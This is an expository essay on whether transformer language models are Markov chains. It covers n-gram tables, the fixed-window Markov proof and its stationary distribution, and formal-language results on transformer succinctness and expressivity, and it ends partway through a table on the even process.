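# Whether a Transformer Language Model Differs in Kind from a Markov Chain, and What the Architecture Argument Settles

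## Markov chains, n-gram models and transformers

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. A program draws one of them, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Much simpler programs have produced text one step at a time for decades, and the best known of them use Markov chains, an idea from early twentieth-century probability theory. So people often dismiss language models by saying that they are just very big Markov chains, and that nobody thinks a Markov chain understands or creates anything. The usual reply is that today's models use a design called the transformer, which makes them fundamentally different.

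### The Markov property

A Markov chain is a random process that moves among a set of states, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state. In symbols, with $X_t$ for the state at step $t$:

$P(X_{t+1} \mid X_1, \dots, X_t) = P(X_{t+1} \mid X_t)$

Under the Markov property, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Most things worth predicting depend on more than the present, and the standard way to model them as Markov chains is to include some of the past in each state. American Scientist's *First Links in the Markov Chain* (2013) illustrates this with weather that can be sunny, cloudy or rainy. If tomorrow's weather depends on yesterday's as well as today's, each state can be a two-day sequence. There are then nine states instead of three, and the process is a Markov chain again. The number of states grows exponentially with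 the length of history each one includes.

The same method works for text. In an order-k Markov model, the next symbol depends only on the last k symbols, and the model becomes an ordinary Markov chain if each sequence of k symbols is treated as a single state. With S different symbols, there are S^k such states. The definition doesn't specify where the transition probabilities come from. They can come from a written table, a formula, or a computation far too large to write down as a table.

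Andrei Markov's work on text grew out of a dispute with a rival mathematician, Pavel Nekrasov. Nekrasov held that the law of large numbers (the rule that averages stabilise as observations accumulate) applies only to independent events, and he based an argument for free will on this claim. Markov proved in 1906 that the law covers dependent events too. In 1913 he added a real example, for which he took the first 20,000 letters of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin* and marked each one by hand as a vowel or a consonant. He found 8,638 vowels, about 43 percent. If neighbouring letters were independent, there would have been about 3,731 pairs of adjacent vowels, but he counted 1,104. These totals imply that the next letter is a vowel about 13 percent of the time after a vowel and about 66 percent of the time after a consonant. Those two figures and their complements form the full transition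 table of a two-state chain. Markov wanted to test his theorem, and Link notes in *Traces of the Mouth* (2006) that Markov did not comment on what the counts might mean for language.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used the method in reverse, to generate text. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he produced a series of approximations to English, first from letters and then from whole words. For the last of them, he needed each word to follow the one before it as often as it does in real English. He had no table of word pairs, so he picked a word in a book, opened the book at another page, read until the same word turned up, wrote down the word after it, and repeated the process with that word. The result begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer that the character". Shannon noted that such samples have coherent structure over about twice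 the range considered in making them, and that the labour becomes enormous at the next stage.

Finding the next word by flipping through a book would give the same chain as drawing it from a complete table of word pairs, because the probabilities are the same, even though the two procedures have almost nothing else in common.

### A table of counts

When people say "just a Markov chain" of a language model, they mostly have in mind a count-based n-gram model, which predicts the next word from how often it followed the preceding n-1 words in some corpus. With n = 2 it is a bigram model and looks back one word. With n = 3 it is a trigram model and looks back two. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use a corpus small enough to do by hand:

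- I am Sam
- Sam I am
- I do not like green eggs and ham

Each sentence gets a start marker and an end marker, which are counted as words. The probability that one word follows another is the number of times the pair occurs divided by the number of times the first word occurs. "I" occurs three times, twice before "am" and once before "do", so the probability that "am" follows "I" is 2/3 and the probability that "do" follows it is 1/3.

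| Present word | Next word, with its probability |
|---|---|
| (start) | I 2/3, Sam 1/3 |
| I | am 2/3, do 1/3 |
| am | Sam 1/2, (end) 1/2 |
| Sam | I 1/2, (end) 1/2 |
| do | not 1 |
| not | like 1 |
| like | green 1 |
| green | eggs 1 |
| eggs | and 1 |
| and | ham 1 |
| ham | (end) 1 |

A sentence is generated by beginning at the start marker and drawing each word at random from the previous word's row, until the end marker is drawn. The probability of generating "I am" is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 2/9. That is twice the probability of "I am Sam", although "I am" is not one of the three sentences. "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham" is also possible, with probability 1/18. Even this table can produce sentences that nobody put into it, so novelty in that thin sense is a very easy test to pass.

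All three words of "I like ham" are in the corpus, but "like" never follows "I", so a bigram model gives it a probability of 0/3 there. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the whole sentence also gets zero. In a trigram model, the probability of "ham" after "I like" is undefined, because the pair "I like" never occurs in the corpus and the estimate is zero divided by zero.

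Engineers use smoothing to give unseen pairs some probability, taken from the pairs that did occur. The simplest version adds one to every count. Ten words and the end marker can follow "I", so "I like" rises from 0 to 1/14, while "I am" drops from 2/3 to 3/14. But "I green" also gets 1/14. Nothing in the table favors "like" over "green" after "I", and falling back on the frequency of single words doesn't help, since both words occur once.

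Training an n-gram model on more text gives it examples of more word sequences, but lengthening the context increases the number of possible sequences it has never seen. Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and measured their perplexity on fresh text, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is in effect choosing among. Longer contexts improved prediction, with perplexity falling from 962 with no context to 170 with one word and 109 with two. But even a large text contains only a tiny fraction of the possible longer sequences. The complete works of Shakespeare have some 885,000 words, against about 7 × 10^17 possible four-word sequences. "It cannot be" has only six continuations in that corpus, and one sentence the four-word model produced, "It cannot be but so", is copied from *King John*. A system called infini-gram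 can look up sequences of any length in a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, so storage is no longer the main obstacle. The remaining problem is that people keep writing new sentences, which can't be looked up because no corpus contains them.

### What a transformer does

A transformer starts by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*).

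Each token then becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that training has adjusted so that tokens used in similar ways have similar lists. "Hard" and "difficult" have similar embeddings, so what the network learns about a hard decision can carry over to a difficult one. In a table of counts, the two words are unrelated rows, and the counts for one don't help with predictions for the other. The network also mixes in numbers for each token's position to keep track of word order.

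In the next step, called attention, the network computes weights for each position from the content of the tokens up to that point, and uses them to blend information from those tokens into the current one. At the word "it", the network can give a large weight to the noun that "it" refers to, which may be one word back or three hundred, whereas a bigram table always uses the preceding word. After attention, a small network updates the list at each position. These two operations make up a layer, and a transformer stacks many layers, each working on the output of the one below.

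At the top, the network converts the list at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, then

$p_i = e^{u_i/\tau} / \sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting the user or developer chooses. Jurafsky and Martin give a toy case with a vocabulary of four words to follow "So long and thanks for". The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and -0.5 for "that". At temperature 1, "all" has a probability of 0.44. At 0.5 it has 0.59, and at 0.1 it has 0.95, so that nearly every draw gives the same word. At 10 the four words are almost level. Temperature leaves the scores as they are and changes only how far the draw favours the top ones. Always taking the most probable token makes for generic, repetitive text, while drawing at temperature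 1 lets in too many odd words, because the rare tokens are so numerous that their small probabilities add up.

The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. The context window limits how many tokens the network can take into account at once. In large models, it holds tens or hundreds of thousands of words, or more. Tokens that have dropped out of the window do not affect which token is chosen next, and the proof that such a model is a Markov chain starts from this fact.

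A transformer can predict the next token even after a sequence nobody has ever written, because it doesn't store a separate row of probabilities for each sequence. It applies the same arithmetic to any sequence that fits in its context window and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The prediction may be poor, but it draws on whatever the model learned from similar sequences in training.

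Training sets the network's internal numbers, called weights. In pre-training, the network processes an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. At each position, it receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and an algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that penalty. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and bias terms and was pre-trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Jurafsky and Martin list three further stages: instruction tuning, on examples of requests with suitable responses; preference alignment, on pairs of responses of which a person or another model has picked the better; and reinforcement learning, on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Pre-training and counting both aim to find the probabilities that make the training text most likely. The reward stages instead push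 the model toward responses that score well, however rare such responses were in the corpus.

### Three questions under one phrase

In his notes *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023, last updated April 2026), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that "contemporary LLMs are finite-order Markov models" because their context length is fixed. He doesn't mean this as a criticism. He writes that Markov models of language are old and that students build them in a first programming course, but that nobody has come close to these results with the older models. On his account, the network adds a complicated kind of smoothing across contexts, which lets it make predictions where a table would have no entry. He draws no conclusion about understanding in these notes.

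*LLMs and Markov Chains*, a Freethought Blogs post from December 2025, argues the other side. It calls transformers "very non-Markovian by design" because up to a million earlier tokens can affect the next one. The post concedes that the whole context could be treated as a single state, but calls this a cheat. With 100,000 possible tokens and a window of a million, there would be 10^5,000,000 states. The post argues that almost every transition between them would have a probability of 0 or 1, so there would be little point in talking about probability.

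The charge of cheating is weak, because putting the history into the state is the ordinary way to build an order-k model. The claim about zeros and ones is true of a table of counts, because a passage of a million tokens occurs at most once in a corpus and so has at most one recorded successor. It is false of a trained transformer, where the softmax gives every token a probability above zero and usually spreads most of the probability over several tokens. The post's later explanation of temperature depends on that spread. The argument against calling a transformer a Markov chain therefore applies to a count-based n-gram model, not to a transformer. The post's objection that almost anything counts as a Markov chain if the state space is large enough is stronger, because classifying a system as a Markov chain then tells us very little about it.

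Shalizi and the post mostly answer different questions. One is whether a language model satisfies the definition of a Markov chain, which can be settled by proof and depends on the window and on how the program draws tokens. Another is whether the model works like a table of counts, by retrieving how often one thing followed another. Answering that requires taking trained networks apart, or testing them on sequences where retrieval and other methods would give different results. The "Sam" table satisfies the definition and works by counts, but a transformer could satisfy the definition and work quite differently, just as Shannon's book and a printed table can produce the same chain in different ways. A third question, the one most people care about, is whether either answer bears on understanding or creativity.

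An architecture argument infers what a model can or cannot understand or create from how it is built. Sceptics argue that a language model is a Markov chain, or a next-word predictor, and so cannot understand. The phrase "stochastic parrot" is a version of this argument. Defenders argue that because a transformer has attention, layers and embeddings, something richer than statistics must be going on. Both arguments need a further premise connecting the model's construction to its abilities, and people seldom state it. An untrained transformer is a counterexample to the defenders' argument, because it has all the same attention, layers and embeddings but produces gibberish.

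How a system works internally can still matter. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by retrieving replies that a large team has written in advance for everything a questioner might say. According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers generally agree that this machine, now known as Blockhead, would not be intelligent however well it talked, because intelligence depends partly on the kind of processing behind the behaviour. They propose starting from the null hypothesis that a language model is only a Blockhead and looking for evidence against it. If they are right, the mechanism matters far more than whether the system meets the definition of a Markov chain, because Blockhead and a machine that worked out each reply afresh could have identical transition probabilities and so be the same Markov chain.

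## The proof that a language model with a fixed context window is a Markov chain

A language model with a fixed context window is a Markov chain if a state is defined as all the text in the window, not just the latest word. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) set out the proof in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* and drew conclusions about what such a model would write if it ran forever. The proof is short and requires so few assumptions about the model that it also applies to a table of word counts.

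### States and steps

Let $T$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $K$ the number that fit in the window. A state is any sequence of one to $K$ tokens. At each step, the model uses the present state to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program draws one token and appends it. If the window was already full, the oldest token drops out. The resulting sequence is the next state. The weights stay the same, and tokens that have dropped out are no longer part of the model's input, so the probability of each next state depends only on the present state.

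With two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, there are 2 states of one token, 4 of two tokens and 8 of three, which makes 14. Each has two possible successors. Four of the 14 rows look like this:

| Present state | Next state after drawing 0 | Next state after drawing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 01 |
| 01 | 010 | 011 |
| 011 | 110 | 111 |
| 111 | 110 | 111 |

Short states gain a digit, while full ones drop their first digit to make room for the new one. A transition matrix arranges the same information in a square grid, with a row and a column for every state. Here it has 14 × 14 = 196 entries, only 28 of which are above zero. In general, each state has $T$ successors, and the share of nonzero entries is $(T-1)/(T^K-1)$, which is 1/7 here.

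Zekri and colleagues filled in such a matrix for a tiny transformer. They trained it on a sequence of 40 digits in which each new digit is 0 if the sum of the previous three is even and 1 if it is odd. Then they prompted the model with each possible state and recorded the probabilities it produced.

*Transformers as Markov processes*, a philosopher's blog post, points to the line in a small public implementation of GPT that crops the text to the window's length. If the states were single tokens, the model would clearly not be a Markov chain, as Zekri notes in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2025), the slides of a talk on the paper. Two people who disagree about whether a transformer "is Markov" can therefore both be right, if one takes the states to be tokens and the other takes them to be windows.

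### The long run

Zekri and colleagues prove that if the program never stops, the probabilities of the windows converge to a single stationary distribution, whatever the prompt was. A distribution $\pi$ over the states is stationary if another step leaves it unchanged, which means $\pi Q = \pi$, where $Q$ is the transition matrix.

This result requires every token to always have a probability above zero, which the Markov property did not. The softmax guarantees this at any temperature above zero. Since $K$ draws replace the entire contents of a full window, any full window can then turn into any other in exactly $K$ steps. A window of one repeated token can also follow itself in a single step, so the chain has no fixed period that would prevent it from converging. A finite chain with these properties has exactly one limiting distribution. Windows that are not yet full have probability zero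 in that distribution, because the text never gets shorter.

The proof also gives a bound on the speed. For $n \ge K$,

$|(Q^n)_{ij} - \pi_j| \le (1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K \rfloor - 1}$

Here $(Q^n)_{ij}$ is the probability of going from state $i$ to state $j$ in $n$ steps, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in $K$ steps. A higher temperature evens out the token probabilities and raises $\varepsilon$. The toy model took about 300 steps to converge at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not converged after a million steps.

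The rule behind the training data explains why. A sequence that always obeys the rule stays in one of four loops. The window 000 is followed by another 0, and 111 by another 1. The windows 010 and 101 alternate, and the other four (001, 011, 110, 100) repeat in that order. A model that never broke the rule would therefore have four possible long-run patterns, and the prompt would determine which one it followed. The trained network gives the wrong digit a small probability, and it can move between loops only by producing a wrong digit. This happens often at temperature 2 and almost never at 0.2.

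Real programs often break the assumption by always choosing the most probable token or by sampling from only the most probable few. The model is still a Markov chain under these settings, but it may have several limits, as the perfect rule-follower does.

The bound is too loose to be useful at realistic model sizes. The probabilities of reaching the $T^K$ full windows in $K$ steps add up to 1, so the smallest of them cannot exceed $1/T^K$. For OpenAI's GPT-3, with 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048, that is about 10^-9628, and the bound stays above one half for more than 10^9630 tokens. A loose bound doesn't prove that convergence is slow. A model that picked every token uniformly at random would reach its stationary distribution once it had replaced every token in the window, yet its bound would be just as loose. Shalizi, who expected a limit of this kind before he knew of the proof, also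 warned that convergence might be too slow to matter in practice.

As long as an ordinary chat fits in the window, it stays as far as possible from the stationary distribution, because every state it passes through has probability zero under that distribution. The user also keeps adding text that the model did not generate, and the program stops when the model produces an end-of-reply token. The idealised chain would continue past that token. If we gave it a single permanent "stopped" state instead, it would eventually end up there, and its only stationary distribution would put all the probability on that state.

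This makes the stationary distribution an unlikely explanation for the faults people notice in chatbots. Once the chain reaches it, the probabilities stop changing but the chain keeps moving from window to window, so it need not fall into the deterministic loop of repetitions that Zekri and colleagues suggest. A fair coin's probabilities are fixed from the first toss, and its results don't fall into a loop. Zekri and colleagues also link the incoherence of text at high temperatures to faster convergence. Raising the temperature does speed up convergence in the toy model, but it also changes every draw. A model at a very high temperature produces nonsense within a sentence, long before it has filled its window.

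The stationary distribution would also be a poor proxy for understanding, as the toy rule shows. Suppose one model follows the rule 99 percent of the time and another tosses a fair coin for every digit. Each full window has two possible predecessors, and the rule leads to it from exactly one of them. In both models, the probabilities of reaching the window from its two predecessors therefore add up to 1, which makes all eight windows equally likely in the long run. The two models have the same stationary distribution, although one has the rule almost right and the other has learned nothing. The stationary distribution also doesn't depend on the prompt, and it is hard to see how one could judge whether a model had understood a question without looking at how its answer depends on the question.

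Zekri and colleagues write of predicting how well a model "understands language", by which they mean how close its transition probabilities are to those of real text. They derive an upper limit on the average error and estimate it for eight Llama and Gemma models from the vocabulary size, the length of the embeddings and the number of training tokens. Within each family, models with a lower estimate score higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. But the estimate leaves out the terms that describe the training text, which the researchers had no access to, so a model trained on the same number of randomly shuffled words would get the same figure. The estimate is also slightly lower for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 than for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, because the smaller model has shorter embeddings and the other two numbers are equal. The correlation seems to arise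 mainly because the better models had more training data.

### Any model with a window

The proof that a language model is a Markov chain requires only a function that takes in at most $K$ tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. It doesn't depend on attention, embeddings or layers. Zekri and colleagues say that their analysis holds for any model with a fixed, finite vocabulary and context window. A bigram table is the case $K = 1$. If smoothing has removed its zeros, it also has a unique stationary distribution, as does an untrained transformer with random weights.

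They do exclude recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a list of numbers from each step to the next. Those numbers can hold traces of a token from any distance back, so the last $K$ tokens are not enough to determine the prediction. But on a real computer the list can take only finitely many values, so a recurrent network that generates text is also a finite Markov chain if we include the list in the state.

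The definition doesn't specify how a model gets its probabilities, but the size of the matrix suggests that counting transitions in the training text isn't enough. For GPT-3, Zekri and colleagues count about 10^9632 nonzero transitions, while the training text has about 5 × 10^11 tokens. Each token provides at most one example of a transition, so a model that only counted would have evidence for about one transition in 10^9620.

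Zekri notes that GPT-3's matrix is too large to store, but that running the network once produces any single row. The toy model has 12,688 weights for a matrix with 28 nonzero entries, so it could easily have fitted each entry separately. GPT-3 has about 175 billion weights for 10^9632 nonzero entries, so it cannot set each entry independently and must use the same weights for enormous numbers of contexts. The theorem does not establish what the network computes with those weights or whether the result is any good.

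Zekri and colleagues also compared language models directly with counting, on a much smaller scale. They put a sequence from a Markov chain into the prompt and measured how far a model's predictions were from the chain's true probabilities. For a random chain with 3 states, Google's Gemma 2B did about as well as a method that counts the transitions in the prompt. For a chain with 700 states, it did better. That chain came from Brownian motion, a random path that moves in small steps, and the small steps help any method that treats neighbouring values alike. A count table has separate rows for 350 and 351, and a prompt of a few hundred steps leaves many of its 700 rows empty. The 700-state result is hard to explain if Gemma was only tallying transitions in its prompt. Counting had the lower error on another chain, which has nine states and a structure that theorists designed to be hard to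 learn.

### Notes, tools and summaries

The proof assumes that the window contains everything that can affect the next token, which is false for many current systems. An agent, a model that a program runs in a loop with access to tools, can save a note to a file and read it after the original text has left the window. Two copies of the agent might then have identical windows but behave differently later because their files differ, so the window alone is no longer a state in the sense the definition requires.

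As with weather that depends on two days, we can put the missing information into the state. If a state consists of the window and the contents of the file, the agent is a Markov chain again. The chain is still finite if the disk is finite, though it has far more states. But it may no longer have a fixed order, because a note can carry information across any amount of text, and there may be no number $k$ such that the last $k$ tokens always suffice to predict the next. Shalizi's reading list has a heading for designs that might get "beyond finite-order Markov models", and most of the work under it gives the network some kind of lasting memory. Such a model would have no fixed order, but with finite memory it would still be a finite Markov chain.

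When the window fills up, some programs use the model to summarise the older text and then replace that text with the summary. The system is still a Markov chain, though with different transitions, as long as the state records whether the program is in the middle of summarising. The next window then depends only on the present state and on random draws. But each summary shortens the text, so the argument that only full windows matter in the long run no longer works, and convergence would need a new proof.

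Web searches and user messages are harder to fit into the proof because they bring in information that neither the window nor the saved files determine. We can treat this information as outside input, but then the chain describes only what happens between inputs. Or we can extend the state to include the user and the web, which keeps the Markov property but gives us a chain that nobody could write down or use.

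By the same reasoning, any computer with finite memory and a source of random numbers is a finite Markov chain. Its state is the complete contents of its memory, and the next state depends on those contents and the next random number. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 10^41,000,000,000 possible states, compared with 10^9628 for GPT-3. A chess program and a weather simulation running on that laptop are Markov chains in this sense, so being a finite Markov chain rules out almost nothing that a real computer can do. Most computers generate their random numbers with an ordinary program. If we count that program's memory as part of the state, every transition probability becomes 0 or 1, and a language model running on the laptop becomes a deterministic machine that writes the same text as before.

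### "Just a Markov model"

Shalizi accepts the equivalence. A heading in his notes contrasts "It's Just a Markov Model" with "You Can Do That with Just a Markov Model", which he follows with a string of exclamation and question marks. He takes the same attitude to attention, which he regards as a form of kernel smoothing, a statistical method from the 1960s that averages known examples and gives more weight to similar ones. He writes that a large and able group of researchers worked on such methods for years and achieved nothing like the results of today's language models. He takes this as a reason to ask what statisticians have been missing about tools they thought they understood.

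If earlier Markov models and modern language models belong to the same mathematical class, the class cannot explain why the modern ones are better. Shalizi proposes an experiment to test what the alternatives could do with the same resources, using Lempel-Ziv, a compression method that builds a dictionary of sequences that recur in a text and is the basis of programs such as gzip. Every sensible compression method implies a probability model. If it encodes a text in $\ell$ bits, we can assign that text the probability $2^{-\ell}$, and a program can generate new text from those probabilities. Shalizi would give a Lempel-Ziv program as much memory for its dictionary as a large language model has for its weights, train it on the same text, and put it into a chatbot in place of the neural network.

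He expects the two to have similar perplexity, because with enough data Lempel-Ziv compresses almost any statistically stable source as well as any method can. He allows that even the whole web may not be enough data, and that developers may have refined neural networks to learn quickly from web text. He is more curious about how the dictionary chatbot would compare in other respects. The closest attempt he knew of in December 2024 was a 2023 paper by Delétang and colleagues, which as he reads it used ordinary gzip without giving it the same capacity as the language model. A fair version of the experiment would help to separate two explanations for the success of today's models, which the Markov theorem can't do. If the dictionary chatbot held a decent conversation, much of that success would be due to the amount of text and memory. If it produced gibberish, the success would be due to the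 way a transformer applies what it has learned in one context to another.

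## Formal results on size and memory

Two models can give the same output for every input and still differ in how long a description they need and how much they have to remember. A multiplication table for all pairs of six-digit numbers has 810 billion entries, while the instructions for long multiplication fit on a page and give the same answers. Methods can also differ in memory. To check whether a row of coins shows an even number of heads, one person can walk along it remembering only "even" or "odd", while another looks over the whole row again at every coin. A recurrent network works like the first person and a transformer like the second. The proof that a language model is a Markov chain concerns only the transition probabilities, so it does not cover these differences.

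Theorists study size and memory with formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings, such as parity, the set of all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. A machine recognises a language if it accepts exactly the strings in that language. A finite automaton has a fixed, finite set of states and reads symbols one by one. The languages that finite automata can recognise are called regular languages. Parity is regular, and an automaton needs only two states to recognise it.

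The strings that an order-k Markov table can produce also form a regular language, and an automaton can recognise them with about one state per row of the table. So if a language needs a huge automaton, any table that produces exactly that language must be huge too.

### Shorter descriptions

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that transformers are doubly exponentially more succinct than finite automata and exponentially more succinct than recurrent networks. A machine's size here is the length of its shortest description in bits. One kind of machine is exponentially more succinct than another if, for some positive constants $c$ and $d$, there is a series of languages that the first kind can recognize with size $s$ and the second only with size greater than $2^{cs^d}$. For a doubly exponential gap, the second kind needs a size greater than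 $2^{2^{cs^d}}$.

The proof uses strings that contain a count. A simple version has four binary digits, a letter and a # sign in each block, and the digits go up by one each time:

0000a#0001b#0010a# … #1111b#

At each #, a transformer can attend to the previous # and compare the two numbers digit by digit. For N-digit numbers, the number of operations grows in proportion to N, but the shortest string that passes the check has 2^N blocks.

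An automaton can't go back to the previous block, so its current state has to hold everything it needs. If an automaton with S states accepts any string, it accepts one shorter than S symbols. This is because it must enter some state twice when reading a string of S or more symbols, and it still accepts the string if we remove the symbols between the two visits. For N = 15, the shortest valid string has 557,056 symbols, so the automaton needs more than 557,056 states, while the transformer needs only a few dozen attention operations.

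To get the second exponential, Bergsträßer and colleagues arranged the blocks in a grid, using each block's binary number as its column. Attention can then find the most recent earlier block with the same number, which is the cell in the same column of the previous row, and check one row against the next. The rows record the successive steps of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, as it counts in binary on a tape of $2^n$ cells. The full count takes at least $2^{2^n}$ rows, so an automaton needs more than $2^{2^n}$ states. That is over 4 billion for n = 5 and about $10^{308}$ for n = 10, while the transformer's size is only polynomial in n. The transformer can stay this small because the count is written in the string, and it only compares each part with an earlier part that it can still read.

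The result holds under narrow conditions. It assumes unique hard attention, in which each attention step puts all its weight on one position, whereas real transformers spread the weight across positions with a softmax. Bergsträßer and colleagues left the succinctness of softmax transformers to later work. The gap also holds for specially built families of languages, and a transformer is not always the smaller machine, since the best known way of converting certain automata into transformers can produce a transformer exponentially larger than the automaton. Even at n = 5, the valid strings are far too long for a context window of a million tokens. The theorem shows that a small transformer exists, not that training would find it.

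Compactness can also make a transformer of this kind very hard to analyse, even for someone who has its full description. Deciding whether it accepts at least one string can take memory exponential in its size, while the same question takes only polynomial time for a deterministic finite automaton.

### Languages that transformers miss

With fixed precision, meaning a fixed number of digits for every value, recurrent networks can recognise all regular languages, but transformers can recognise only some of them.

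Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, determined exactly which languages a transformer can recognize if it has softmax attention, fixed precision and no information about positions. These are the languages whose smallest automaton never returns to a state it has left. Such a transformer can detect that an *a* has occurred, or that a *b* has occurred after an *a*, because these facts stay true for the rest of the string. It cannot recognize parity, which is whether the number of 1s is even or odd, because every 1 switches the answer and the automaton keeps returning to states it has left.

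They then trained transformers of this kind, and LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The transformers reached 100 percent on all five languages that the theory allowed and on none of the seven that it ruled out. The best accuracy over 15 runs on four of the tasks was:

| Task | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| First symbol is the right one | 100% | 100% |
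| Last symbol is the right one | 64.8% | 100% |
| Brackets balance, at most two deep | 83.4% | 100% |
| Number of 1s is even | 52.1% | 100% |

The LSTMs had the same training data, so the data can't explain the failures.

Real transformers have information about positions, which makes parity possible in principle. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer by hand that recognises parity at any length. Its first layer computes the number of 1s as a fraction of the length. If there are k of them, the second layer checks whether position k is odd or even, using one attention head that gives more weight to odd positions and another that gives more weight to even ones. The fractions get finer as strings get longer, so this design needs increasing precision. However, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention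 Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, note that transformers don't learn parity in practice.

### The even process

Shalizi's notes on language models contain a related example, the even process, which has two hidden states. In state A, it writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, staying in A after a 0 and moving to B after a 1. In state B, it always writes 1 and goes back to A. The 1s therefore come in blocks of even length, while the 0s can come in any number.

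A binary process can be predicted with one bit of memory and still be impossible for any Markov chain of finite order to produce. In one such process, the bit records whether the number of 1s since the latest 0 is even or odd. If it is even, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and if it is odd, the next symbol must be 1. As *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* explains, the process has infinitely many forbidden strings (010, 01110, 0111110 and so on), none of which contains another. An order-k model covers only k + 1 symbols at a time, so it cannot rule out the longer ones.

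When the last k symbols are all 1s, an order-k model cannot determine whether the process is in A or B. If k is even, a run of k 1s requires the coin to come up 1 exactly k/2 times, whether the run starts in A or in B, so such runs precede a fraction $2^{-k/2}$ of positions, about 3 percent for k = 10 and about one in 10^15 for k = 100. Since the process spends two thirds of its time in A and one third in B, the model's best estimate of the probability of a 1 there is 2/3. The true probability is 1/2 in A and 1 in B, so the model will sometimes end a block after an odd number of 1s.

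A long window therefore loses very little accuracy on this source. Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026), in *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, proved a similar result for a broad class of sources with hidden states. If the effect of a wrong guess about the hidden state fades as more symbols arrive, the error from using only the last M symbols shrinks exponentially with M. Their result also assumes that every hidden state can produce every symbol. State B of the even process can't, but the process shows the same exponential decline.

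Shalizi mainly objects to how a fixed-window model describes the process. He argues that, with more data, such a model can only add ever longer contexts, "each as its own special rule", and will never switch to the simple two-state version. This is true of tables. An order-10 table needs 232 rows, one for every ten-symbol string the process can produce, and an order-20 table needs 28,656. A variable-length model, which uses only as much history as each case requires, needs only 11 and 21 contexts, but it still needs a new one for each extra symbol of history. An earlier paper that Shalizi co-wrote, *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, concludes that variable-length models cannot handle the even process, because each of the process's two states covers infinitely many histories.

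A transformer can do better by using a single rule for every run of 1s inside its window. Suppose the newest symbol is at position i and attention finds the latest 0 at position j. The i − j symbols after j are all 1s, and their number is even exactly when i and j are both odd or both even. A network that can find the latest 0 and tell odd positions from even ones can therefore use the same rule whether the run has 3 symbols or 3,000. The rule fails when the whole window is 1s, so Shalizi is right that a fixed-window model of the sequence can't be exact, but he is wrong that such a model can improve only by adding special cases.

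### What the rule needs from position encoding

Yang and colleagues proved that transformers with hard attention and no position encoding recognise exactly the star-free languages, a subset of the regular languages that excludes even the simple language of all strings of even length. Such a transformer can find the latest 0, but it can't tell odd positions from even ones. Position encodings built from sine waves that repeat after a whole number of positions provide this information, which allows the transformer to handle the even process. It still can't compute parity, because knowing which positions are odd doesn't help it count 1s scattered among 0s.

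The result for softmax attention is less favourable. In *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) worked out which languages fixed-precision softmax transformers with repeating position codes can recognise. A language qualifies only if, for some number m, its automaton never returns to a state it has left when it reads m symbols at a time. The even process fails this test for every m. With m = 2, for example, 01 takes the automaton from A to B and 10 takes it back. A repeating code is the same at positions a full period apart, so it cannot always show which of two 0s came later.

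That limit applies to strings of unlimited length. In a window of fixed length, attention scores that rise with position can pick out the latest 0. The number of digits these scores need grows only with the logarithm of the window's length. So for any given window, some softmax transformer can follow the rule.

However, training may not produce that transformer. Most current language models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the vectors that attention compares by angles proportional to their positions. With the usual angles, the pattern of rotations never repeats. Jerad and colleagues trained small transformers to recognise strings of even length, again training on strings of up to 40 symbols. None of the seven conventional RoPE settings they tried gave perfect results up to length 500, but a RoPE variant with repeating angles did. Repeating sine-wave codes, which are equally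 expressive in theory, scored 50 percent.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, trained transformers on the even process. The networks' prediction error approached the theoretical minimum at each context length during training. This shows that transformers can learn to predict the process well, but it doesn't show which rule they learn. Only about one position in a thousand follows twenty 1s in a row, so a network with a separate rule for each shorter run would also have almost the minimum error. A prompt with a 0 followed by several hundred 1s would be a better test.

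### Writing the state down

A model can also carry a state forward by writing it into its own text. Suppose a program generates the even process and adds the name of the new state to each symbol, so that "0A" is one token, "1B" another and "1A" a third. The whole process then fits in a bigram table:

| Present token | Next token, with its probability |
|---|---|
| 0A | 0A 1/2, 1B 1/2 |
| 1B | 1A 1 |
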